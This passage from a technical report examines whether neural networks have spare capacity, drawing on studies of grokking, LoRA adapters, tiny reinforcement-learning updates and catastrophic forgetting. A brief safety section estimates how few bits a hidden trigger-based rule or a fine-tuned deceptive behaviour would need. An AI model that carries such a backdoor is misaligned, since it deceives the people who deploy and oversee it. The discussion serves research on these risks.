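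The search side offered two pieces of evidence that larger networks are more compressible. Effective dimensionality fell as width increased, though the calculation left out nearly all the eigenvalues, and one study compressed larger language models more successfully. The storage side objected that the models in that study had a special, easily compressed form and predicted text much worse than ordinary ones. A third view was that spare room might be spread across all the weights, where deleting single weights can't reveal it. The three-weight model shows that this is possible, but researchers have also tried removing flat directions of the loss instead of single weights.

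Most of the evidence on compression favours the storage account. Deletion with retraining did almost the same damage to Llama 2 13B as to Llama 2 7B, and Schoots and colleagues' widened image networks needed far more weights than a solution of fixed size would. However, Finzi and colleagues found that the information in language models grew more slowly than their size. Larger models may therefore be somewhat more compressible, though much less so than the search account predicts.

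Search also can't explain why larger models know more obscure facts. Starting weights may by luck contain the beginnings of a circuit that copies names, but not the founding year of a minor institution. The two accounts may apply to different kinds of knowledge. An algorithm such as long division is short but hard to find, so extra chances to find it help. Most of history and biology consists of details that are easy to find in the text but take room to store.

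### Memorised examples against general features

If mechanisms compete for limited room, a network may be unable to both memorise its examples and learn what they have in common. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), an early toy study at Anthropic, showed this trade-off. Each example was a list of 10,000 features, of which about ten were active. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it.

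With few training examples, the network gave each one its own direction, evenly spaced around a circle. It could restore those examples but not new ones. With many examples, it instead represented five features, with their directions forming a pentagon, and mostly did not represent the other 9,995. Between these extremes, adding data made performance on new examples worse before it got better. For some dataset sizes, a larger network also did worse on new examples than a smaller one.

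The network apparently switched to general features once it had seen enough examples to tell them apart, and a shortage of room for examples was not enough to cause the switch. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, tested this with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. Stronger weight decay should leave room for fewer examples, but it did not make the switch come sooner. The switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times, whatever its frequency. The pattern was less clear in networks that compressed the list into more than two numbers.

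Jermyn also found that a repeated example can compete directly with general features for room. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The repeated example took one of the five places in the pentagon, and the network lost a general feature. Repeating an example only two or three times had no such effect. A network with more room might have kept both, as the storage account predicts.

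### Model size and grokking

Grokking is delayed and often sudden generalisation. A network first learns its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later starts getting the new ones right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how this delay depends on model size.

The task was division modulo a prime number. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The researchers trained two-layer transformers of different widths on half of all possible divisions for a given prime and tested them on the other half. They used ten primes between 97 and 139, and trained each model from ten random starting points for up to 5,000 passes through the data.

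The study measured two times for each model size. The generalisation time is the number of passes the model needs to get 99 percent of the unseen divisions right. The memorisation time is the number of passes it needs to get 99 percent right on a dataset with random answers and the same number of bits as the division examples.

These models can memorise only about 0.8 bits per parameter, likely partly because they were trained with strong weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons at each step), which both discourage memorisation. At that capacity, a model needs about 49,000 parameters to memorise all the training answers for the prime 107, which contain about 38,000 bits.

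In general, the smallest models learned neither the training examples nor the rule, medium-sized models generalised straight away, and larger ones memorised before they generalised. Some models generalised without delay even though they were large enough to memorise first. This happened in at least one run in ten with 137,000 parameters, 2.8 times as many as were needed to memorise the training examples.

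Models switched from generalising immediately to grokking at roughly the size where memorisation became faster than generalisation. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes for this switch fell in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at a model size about a third smaller than predicted.

Extra room made both processes faster. The researchers summarised their measurements with two formulas:

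generalisation time ∝ *P*^(−1.11)

memorisation time ≈ 12 × *e*^(11.1 *f*)

*P* is the number of parameters and *f* is the share of the model's capacity that the training answers would fill. Memorisation takes about 3,100 passes when *f* is a half, about 190 when it is a quarter, and about 37 when it is a tenth. Doubling the model's size takes *f* from a half to a quarter, which makes memorisation 16 times faster but generalisation only about twice as fast.

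By the same formulas, once the answers would fill less than about a tenth of the capacity, further growth speeds up generalisation more than memorisation, so very large models should generalise first again. The formulas also predict that for primes above about 168, no model size would consistently memorise first. The researchers still found models that did for 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tested for 193, 197 and 199.

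The researchers measured memorisation with dropout left on while scoring the training examples. Scoring without dropout made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest change in narrow models, so memorisation probably depends less steeply on size than the formula suggests. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every width, which typically makes wider networks change their output more at each step. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from larger steps rather than from extra room or a luckier start.

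The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on gwern.net, proposes training extremely oversized networks on small, varied datasets at very high learning rates. It suggests these networks would reach a general solution while memorising little. The grokking experiments only partly support this, because larger models generalised sooner but also memorised sooner, and the experiments did not test such extreme settings.

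Room alone also doesn't explain why the larger models went on to learn the rule after memorising the answers. A common explanation is that the general circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Language models in pretraining are different because their training text contains far more information than they can hold, whereas the memorisation formula covers datasets that would fill between 2 and 51 percent of a model. In that range, extra room helped both the general mechanism and memorisation, and when room was short it usually helped memorisation more.

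## Small updates and what they show about spare room

Developers can add many behaviours to a trained model by changing very little of it. In one 2026 experiment, training 13 numbers made a 7-billion-parameter model better at arithmetic problems. An update can be this small because the model already has most of what the behaviour needs. Such an update might work just as well in a model with no spare capacity, so small updates alone don't show that large models have plenty of it.

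### Training along a few random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how small an update can be by restricting training to a few random directions. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + P z

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, P is a fixed table of random numbers with one column per direction, and z is a short list of numbers that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest z that lets the network reach 90 percent of its normal performance.

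The three-weight model from earlier has an intrinsic dimension of 2 if the solution has to be exact, because only a + b and c matter. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the weights in each group must add up to a given number. That makes ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

For a network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750. Among 20 such networks, it varied only by a factor of 1.33, although the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest. It depended much more on whether the network could learn a rule than on the network's size. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of all 50,000 training images, so that the network could only memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000.

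Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to reach the 90 percent standard at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. That standard is lenient here, since it requires only about 82 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task.

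"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" reports an experiment in which the smaller version of RoBERTa was pretrained from scratch. The experiment tracked the intrinsic dimension of six tasks, which is roughly the number of trainable parameters needed to learn each one. It fell steadily as pretraining went on and the model learned more about language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small updates reveal spare capacity. Pretraining fills a model, so if updates were small because the model had room, they should have become larger.

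Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models also had lower intrinsic dimensions. That could be because they have more spare capacity or because they have learned more useful features, and the finding doesn't show which. The measured dimensions are also only estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that they depend on the training algorithm and on how much extra loss one accepts.

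### Low-rank adapters

Random directions are a research tool. In practice, developers who want a small update usually train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They freeze each weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have

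8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

trainable numbers, or 0.39 percent of the original. Their product is still a full-sized matrix, so adding it to W normally changes every weight. An update with few adjustable numbers therefore doesn't leave most of the weights alone.

Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries by training 4.7 million parameters, equal to less than 0.003 percent of the model's total. The adapted model got 73.4 percent right, compared with 73.8 percent after full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. The researchers did not expect such small updates to work for every task, and mentioned a language absent from pretraining as a likely exception.

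In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* worked out more precisely when adapters are good enough, testing ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning if they covered all layers, especially the neuron matrices. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began.

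Adapters can fall short for reasons other than a lack of room. They also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. The researchers attribute this to the way two multiplied matrices respond to training.

Two methods can also reach equal scores by changing a model in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. The smallest update that works is therefore a poor guide to what full fine-tuning does to a model.

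### How many bits an adapter holds

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapter capacity with the random-token method described earlier. They froze a small transformer with 2.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, and then trained adapters on it to memorise random sequences.

| What training adjusted | Trainable numbers | Bits per trainable number |
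|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, neuron matrices only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention matrices only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable number and were still improving when training stopped.

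An experiment by Tan and colleagues bears on whether an adapter needs spare capacity in the frozen model. They also attached adapters to an untrained copy of the small transformer, which had learned nothing and so had all its capacity free. At first, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per number on the untrained copy, compared with 2.80 on the trained one, because the untrained model's output scores were so small that no adapter could raise a token's probability above about 2 percent. After the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, most adapters stored 2 to 7 percent more on the untrained model than on the trained one.

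An adapter can store nearly as much on a trained model as on an untrained one, and its capacity depends mainly on its size and where it sits in the model. But the measurements cover only what the adapter gained. Memorising random tokens may have made the model worse at English, so the small difference doesn't prove that the trained model had spare capacity.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little

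Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict every token of a given answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program usually gives each answer a single score, such as right or wrong, which provides about one bit of information.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, this training provides at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for the model has 3 million trainable numbers, which could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. Rank-1 adapters should therefore have enough capacity for this training, and they did as well as full fine-tuning.

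Such a success reveals little about spare capacity. By the earlier estimate, a model of this size can hold 28.8 billion bits. Even if it were 99.9 percent full, it would have room for another 28.8 million bits, 90 times what this training could provide.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update smaller still. They took the strongest directions in each of the model's weight matrices, mixed them in fixed random ways, and trained only the strengths of the mixtures, using the same strengths for every matrix. Training 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120.

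An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits. That is too few to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems, and very few for a new method of doing arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

The study also reports that the same model, without this training, scored 88 percent on GSM8K in an earlier evaluation, so much of the gain from 76 percent may have come from learning how to present answers in this test. The improvement on a harder set of competition problems, from 64.6 to 74.6 percent, is more impressive. But Llama models hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent on GSM8K. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would also explain why so little was left to learn.

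### How many weights change

Another measure of an update's size is how many weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85 to 94 percent. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all matrices, and training only those weights from the start gave almost the same final model.

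Part of this contrast comes from rounding, because a weight stored in bfloat16 can't change by less than about 1/256 of its value. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 percent of the stored weights stayed the same. A typical step changes a weight by about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, so these small changes can add up. A weight of 0.02 has to change by roughly 0.00008 before its stored bfloat16 value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

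*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a test suited to bfloat16. The earlier study had ignored changes below a fixed size, which can hide real changes in small weights. In the new comparison, reinforcement learning changed 8 to 64 percent of the weights, depending on the model, while supervised fine-tuning changed 81 to 99 percent. Most of the unchanged weights began to change when the researchers raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues.

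Rounding doesn't explain everything, because separate runs on the same model tended to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids a matrix's strongest directions and moves along those where the loss is less curved. This is the best evidence here for the view that updates use spare capacity, since a model can change along these flatter directions without getting worse. But it concerns where an update goes when several directions are available, and a behaviour that needs only a few hundred bits would fit into very little flat space.

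Counting changed weights doesn't show how much spare capacity a model had. The changed weights may already have been in use, and the new behaviour may also depend on weights that didn't change. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen share of a model's weights on classification tasks and got results competitive with adapters, so the weights evidently didn't need to be chosen for being idle.

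### One number for German

A researcher at Goodfire carried out the most extreme experiment in June 2026, on the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues had split into subcomponents. The researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English. To do this, the researcher put multipliers on existing subcomponents and trained only those, without adding new matrices.

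The first attempt used 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. It worked, but it often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. The researcher then read the automatically written descriptions of the 16 and found that most were about foreign languages in general and just one mentioned only German.

Training that one subcomponent's multiplier alone raised the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, as high as if the model gave all of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. The loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. In the best solutions the multiplier became negative, so the subcomponent subtracted what it had previously added. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian got worse, apparently because the subcomponent also responded to Italian, despite its description.

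Training the single number took about four tokens of German text. Ordinary rank-1 adapters, with 55,000 trainable numbers, needed 32 tokens to do equally well. The comparison favours the single number because the decomposition had already used a lot of text, including German, to find the subcomponent.

The edit shows that one number can control a large part of a model's behaviour, but it can't show that the model had spare capacity, because it added nothing new to the model. The weights that process German stayed in place, and one of their contributions changed sign.

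### Scaling, recombining and storing

Whether a small update is evidence of spare capacity depends on what the update does. It can scale a circuit (turn it up or down), recombine circuits by connecting parts that already exist, or store information that the model did not have. The counting argument used earlier for stored facts also gives how much information each kind of update must add to the weights, since picking out one of *N* possible results takes log₂ *N* bits.

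The small model has 9,972 live subcomponents, so choosing one takes about 13 bits. Setting its multiplier to one of 256 values takes another 8. The total is about 21 bits whether the subcomponent contributes to one word or to a whole language, because the update only has to identify the subcomponent and set its multiplier.

Recombining existing parts takes more bits, but how many depends on the number of new connections, not on how complicated the connected parts are. To make the same model complete emoticons as surprised faces, Bushnaq and colleagues connected its existing detector for emoticons to its existing output for the letter "o". Specifying this connection takes about 13 bits for the detector, 16 for the output token and 8 for the strength.

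An update that stores new facts has to hold the information itself, because the model has no existing part that the update could use instead. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, each person's attributes carry 47.6 bits and can occur in any combination. Every possible set of biographies needs different changes to the weights, so the update must hold more information with each person added.

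| Update | What it must specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: turn German off | One subcomponent and a multiplier | 21 |
| Recombine: surprised emoticons | One subcomponent, one output token and a strength | 37 |
| Recombine: 1,000 connections | Two of 10,000 parts and a strength for each connection | 35,000 |
| Store: a million biographies | 47.6 bits for each person | 47.6 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, a million biographies would fill about 24 million parameters. A model with no spare capacity could store them only by losing other information.

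These counts are minimums. Gradient descent may make larger changes than necessary, and even a small update can cause interference. Turning a circuit up tenfold multiplies the noise it adds to other circuits by ten, and every new connection runs through weights that other circuits share. Scaling or recombining circuits may therefore cause some interference in a full model, but the interference doesn't have to grow with the amount of knowledge in those circuits.

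### Which case common behaviours fall under

Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 adapter for GPT-3 with the query matrix it modified, measuring the strength of each along the adapter's four main directions. The adapter had a strength of 6.91 and the original matrix 0.32. The original matrix's strength was 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own strongest ones. This suggests that the adapter amplified directions that were already present but faint, by a factor of about 20. The comparison covers only one matrix, and it can't show what those directions do.

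Tan and colleagues' experiments more clearly separate improving a skill from storing information. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on a small Qwen model, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On one task, adding three-digit numbers, both methods raised the model's accuracy from 77 percent to about 95 percent. To estimate how much the adapter had stored about its 2,000 training examples, they measured how much better the adapted model predicted those answers than comparable new ones. By this measure, the adapter stored about 193 bits with supervised fine-tuning and 57 with reinforcement learning, although it had room for millions, so the model got better at addition with almost no memorising of examples.

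For the second task, the researchers planted secret codes in the training data that the model could not work out, such as a two-digit code for an invented user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in eight-digit codes. It learned the eight-digit codes better the more often they appeared. Reinforcement learning stored none of the information, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded.

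Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore seems mostly to scale and recombine what the model already has, since it reinforces answers the model can already produce. Changes of style and answer format probably work the same way. New facts, names and codes, however, have to be stored. Many fine-tuning datasets require both kinds of learning. When Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters on instructions paired with good answers, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind higher-rank ones, presumably because they had to learn details from the examples as well as copy their style.

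Verilog is probably a mixture as well. A model can reuse circuits it already has for other programming languages, but it has to store any unfamiliar keywords and conventions. Scaling and recombining are harder to tell apart, because researchers can't tell from weight changes alone whether a circuit became stronger or gained a new connection. They would have to trace the circuits before and after training.

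### What this means for safety

A model with almost no spare capacity may still learn an unwanted behaviour easily if it can already produce the components of that behaviour. For example, a model trained on a lot of fiction and online argument can presumably already produce insults, flattery and plausible lies. Fine-tuning may only have to make them more likely, or connect them to a new situation. Limited spare capacity in a small, heavily trained model is therefore not a reliable safeguard against unwanted behaviours.

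Some harmful behaviours also need little storage. A hidden rule to act differently when a particular eight-digit number appears needs about 27 bits for the number and a few dozen more to connect it to an existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning stored 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in Tan and colleagues' eight-digit codes when each code appeared four times in the training data.

Lack of capacity is more likely to limit behaviours that require a lot of new information, such as detailed knowledge of a field that developers removed from the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can't reward what the model never does, but this limit weakens if the behaviour occurs even occasionally. The model gave one secret code ten times in 1,536 attempts, and by the end of training it was about 1.4 times as likely to give it. With longer training, such increases could compound.

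The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, simple classification and small models, and the German experiment removed an ability, which is easier than adding one. Suppressing an unwanted behaviour may take as small an update as creating one, but it can leave the underlying circuits intact. In the German experiment, for example, setting the one multiplier back to 1 would restore the model's German.

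## Whether spare capacity lets a model learn without forgetting

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before, which is called forgetting. Several groups have found that models forget more the longer they have been pretrained. One explanation is that these models have no spare capacity, so storing something new means overwriting something old. The other is that long pretraining makes models so sensitive that even a small change to their weights does a lot of damage, regardless of how much spare capacity they have.

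A model is fragile if its loss on old text is sharply curved. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights of two models by *t* = 0.1 along some direction, and the curvature *h* in that direction is 4 in one model and 400 in the other. The loss on old text rises by ½*ht*², which is 0.02 nats in the first model and 2 nats in the second, even if both had the same loss before fine-tuning.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what should reduce forgetting. One common remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new training.

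| Change | If the model is full | If its weights are fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Adding replay | Preserves old knowledge only at the expense of new learning | Prevents most forgetting and still allows new learning |
| Lowering the learning rate in fine-tuning | No help once there is no room left | Less forgetting |
| Using a larger model trained on the same text | Less forgetting, because there is more room | Less forgetting only if the larger model is less curved or its weights move less |
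| Reducing the curvature at the same size and loss | No difference | Less forgetting |

### How replay works

Marek and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × change in predictions on old data

The change in predictions is zero when the fine-tuned model gives every possible next token the same probability as the frozen copy, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the model's output, so the weights can change a lot as long as the predictions on old text stay the same.

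Most companies don't publish their pretraining text, so Marek and colleagues had the frozen copy generate random text to replay instead. In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it replayed examples it had generated itself.

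Replay also worked on ordinary text. When the 205-million-parameter model from the start of this report learned mathematics, standard fine-tuning made it worse at predicting general web text. Training a low-rank adapter instead led to less learning of mathematics and even more forgetting. The penalty on changed predictions led to the least forgetting, and text the model had generated itself worked as well as the real pretraining text.

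The Verilog experiment gave a similar result in a commercial model. Fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama on about 200,000 Verilog examples lowered its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of the drop. A simpler kind of replay, which trains the model to predict old text in the usual way, was less reliable. When the old text came from another developer's dataset, this replay caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning, possibly because the model had to learn the unfamiliar dataset as well as Verilog.

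This Llama model had been pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter. If heavily trained models of this size were completely full, it should not have been able to learn Verilog without losing general knowledge, even with replay. Perhaps the model still had room, or Verilog needed little of it. The model may also have lost details that the three multiple-choice tests didn't cover.

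Replay can even help a model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that it can reduce the amount of new data a model needs. This suggests that old and new text do not always compete for capacity, since replay should then have made the new task harder to learn.

### A small model with no room left

The best evidence that a model can be too full to learn comes from a much smaller network. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters from scratch until it stopped improving, using mixtures of English and Spanish with a different share of Spanish in each run. A larger share of Spanish improved the model's Spanish and worsened its English, and no mixture gave a low loss on both. Because these runs included both languages from the start, the trade-off reflects a limit on what a model of this size can learn, at least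 with this kind of training, rather than damage during fine-tuning.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained models of this size on Spanish, using replay to protect their English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) learned Spanish without losing any English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter (about 100 billion tokens) lost English as it learned Spanish, and changing the strength of the penalty only improved one language at the expense of the other.

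The experiment shows that a model can reach a point where replay can no longer prevent forgetting without also preventing learning. It doesn't show that the first model, which had less training, was the better one after fine-tuning. That model's English was much worse to begin with, and mediocre English takes less capacity to keep than good English.

Models between these two extremes followed the same pattern. With a weak penalty, every model reached a fixed target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the most heavily trained models did not reach the target within 100 passes through the Spanish data.

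When Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less. Larger models also forgot less when fine-tuned on mathematics, with or without replay. But adding replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

Spare capacity would explain the effect of model size, but larger models may also need smaller updates, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' measurements of intrinsic dimension suggest. Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from size and loss instead of measuring the stored information, and most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

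### When more pretraining makes the final model worse

Springer and colleagues found that, besides increasing forgetting, longer pretraining can leave the fine-tuned model worse overall than if pretraining had stopped earlier, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B (copies of its weights saved at different points in pretraining) and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions.

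Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by 3 percent on a test of instruction-following and 2 percent on science questions. Its overall performance fell to about the level of a checkpoint trained on half as much text. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter.

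Results varied with the task. When Springer and colleagues trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while some of the models' other abilities declined.

A lack of spare capacity can't explain this result by itself. Two models with the same design and size have the same limit on how well they can do old and new tasks together. The one with more pretraining starts closer to that limit, so even if it forgets more, ideal fine-tuning should leave it at least as good as the other. If it ends up worse at both old and new tasks, fine-tuning must have moved its weights to a poorer solution than its capacity allows.

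The type of fine-tuning is also evidence against a shortage of capacity as the cause of forgetting, because learning to follow instructions probably takes too few bits to displace much of what a billion-parameter model knows.

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Both explanations predict less forgetting at that ratio. If the decline depends on tokens per parameter, it would appear in the larger model at about 17 trillion tokens.

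### Damage from random noise

To study fragility more directly, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. With more training, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell because the model itself was improving, then rose because the damage from the noise grew faster than the model improved. With more noise, the rise began earlier.

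Noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so the damage can't come from new information competing for space. The damage could still depend on how full the model is, because the same disturbance may destroy more in a model that stores more.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Developers can compensate by choosing a smaller learning rate for a more sensitive model, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, the most heavily trained models were still worse at predicting web text after learning mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks.

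*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. It compared copies of a model fine-tuned with and without a slight disturbance to training, to see whether they reached compatible solutions. Longer pretraining made the copies more compatible in small image networks, but sometimes made them less compatible in language models.

### Why learning more can make a network more fragile

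Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network that simply multiplies its input by two matrices in a row. During pretraining, the product of the two matrices has to match a target matrix A:

loss = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²

The target consists of *d* features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, and training learns the strongest feature first, then the next strongest, and so on. Learning feature *n* lowers the loss by σₙ². But it also gives noise another way to affect the output. To produce a feature of strength σₙ, each layer needs weights of about √σₙ, and these multiply any noise in the other layer. If the noise in each weight has a typical size of γ, learning feature *n* increases the average damage by 2*d*γ²σₙ. The overall effect on the loss with noise is

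change in loss = 2*d*γ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2*d*γ² − σₙ)σₙ

Suppose *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, so that 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage from noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and adds 0.15 in damage. Once the network has learned all the strong features, further training therefore reduces its loss without noise but increases its loss when noise is present.

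This network becomes fragile even though it has enough weights to learn the whole target. The features it learns late cause the harm because their benefit is small. In a language model, these could be the rare facts and fine details learned late in training.

The analysis of fine-tuning is less convincing as a model of language, because the network has to learn a second matrix that gives different answers to the same inputs. No network of any size could do both tasks, whereas a language model can tell English from Spanish and respond differently to each. The analysis does show why longer training gives fine-tuning more to damage, since fine-tuning moves learned features away from their correct strength but leaves features the network never learned at zero.

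### The learning rate before and after pretraining ends

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link fragility to the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end, which allows the weights to settle where the loss is more sharply curved.

A loss of ½*hw*² shows why. Its slope is *hw*, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

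new *w* = *w* − η*hw* = (1 − η*h*)*w*

If η*h* is greater than 2, each step overshoots and leaves *w* further from zero. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. Large language models use a more complicated training algorithm, and nobody has proved that the same rule applies to them.

SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B provide a test because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated each model's curvature by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The estimate stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also increased sharply when the rate fell.

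If forgetting increased only because the model was gradually running out of spare capacity, it should also have increased during the long phase of constant learning rate. However, a model may store more fine detail once the learning rate falls, so the jump in forgetting could partly reflect a late increase in stored information. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the lower learning rate caused the jump.

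Lowering the learning rate can't be the only cause of this fragility, either. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more text were still more fragile. But longer runs on such a schedule also spend more steps at low learning rates, which may explain some of the difference.

A higher learning rate in fine-tuning makes a model forget more. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at different learning rates, then compared versions of the same model that fitted the new data equally well. The versions trained at a higher rate had lost more of their other abilities, and their internal activity had changed more. Each comparison used the same starting model, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference.

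Training at a low learning rate is slow, though. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of steps and brought little further benefit. Replay let them train at a high rate, and so much faster, without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

### Same size, same loss, less forgetting

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to change a model's curvature without changing its size. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using sharpness-aware minimisation. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. Each step takes about twice as much computation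 as usual.

Lower curvature should mean less forgetting, according to the formula ½*ht*². Watts and colleagues tested this by training models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and then fine-tuning them on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on web text by 0.5 nats in models trained the standard way, but by only 0.1 nats in models trained for low curvature, which learned the code equally well. The advantage was larger in models with longer pretraining.

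The low-curvature models still forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning. They made this comparison in case low-curvature training had only been slower and left the models less fully trained. They also measured the curvature directly for models fine-tuned on code, and it was lower in the direction fine-tuning had moved the weights. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially after long pretraining, so it is better used as a rough upper limit than as an exact prediction.

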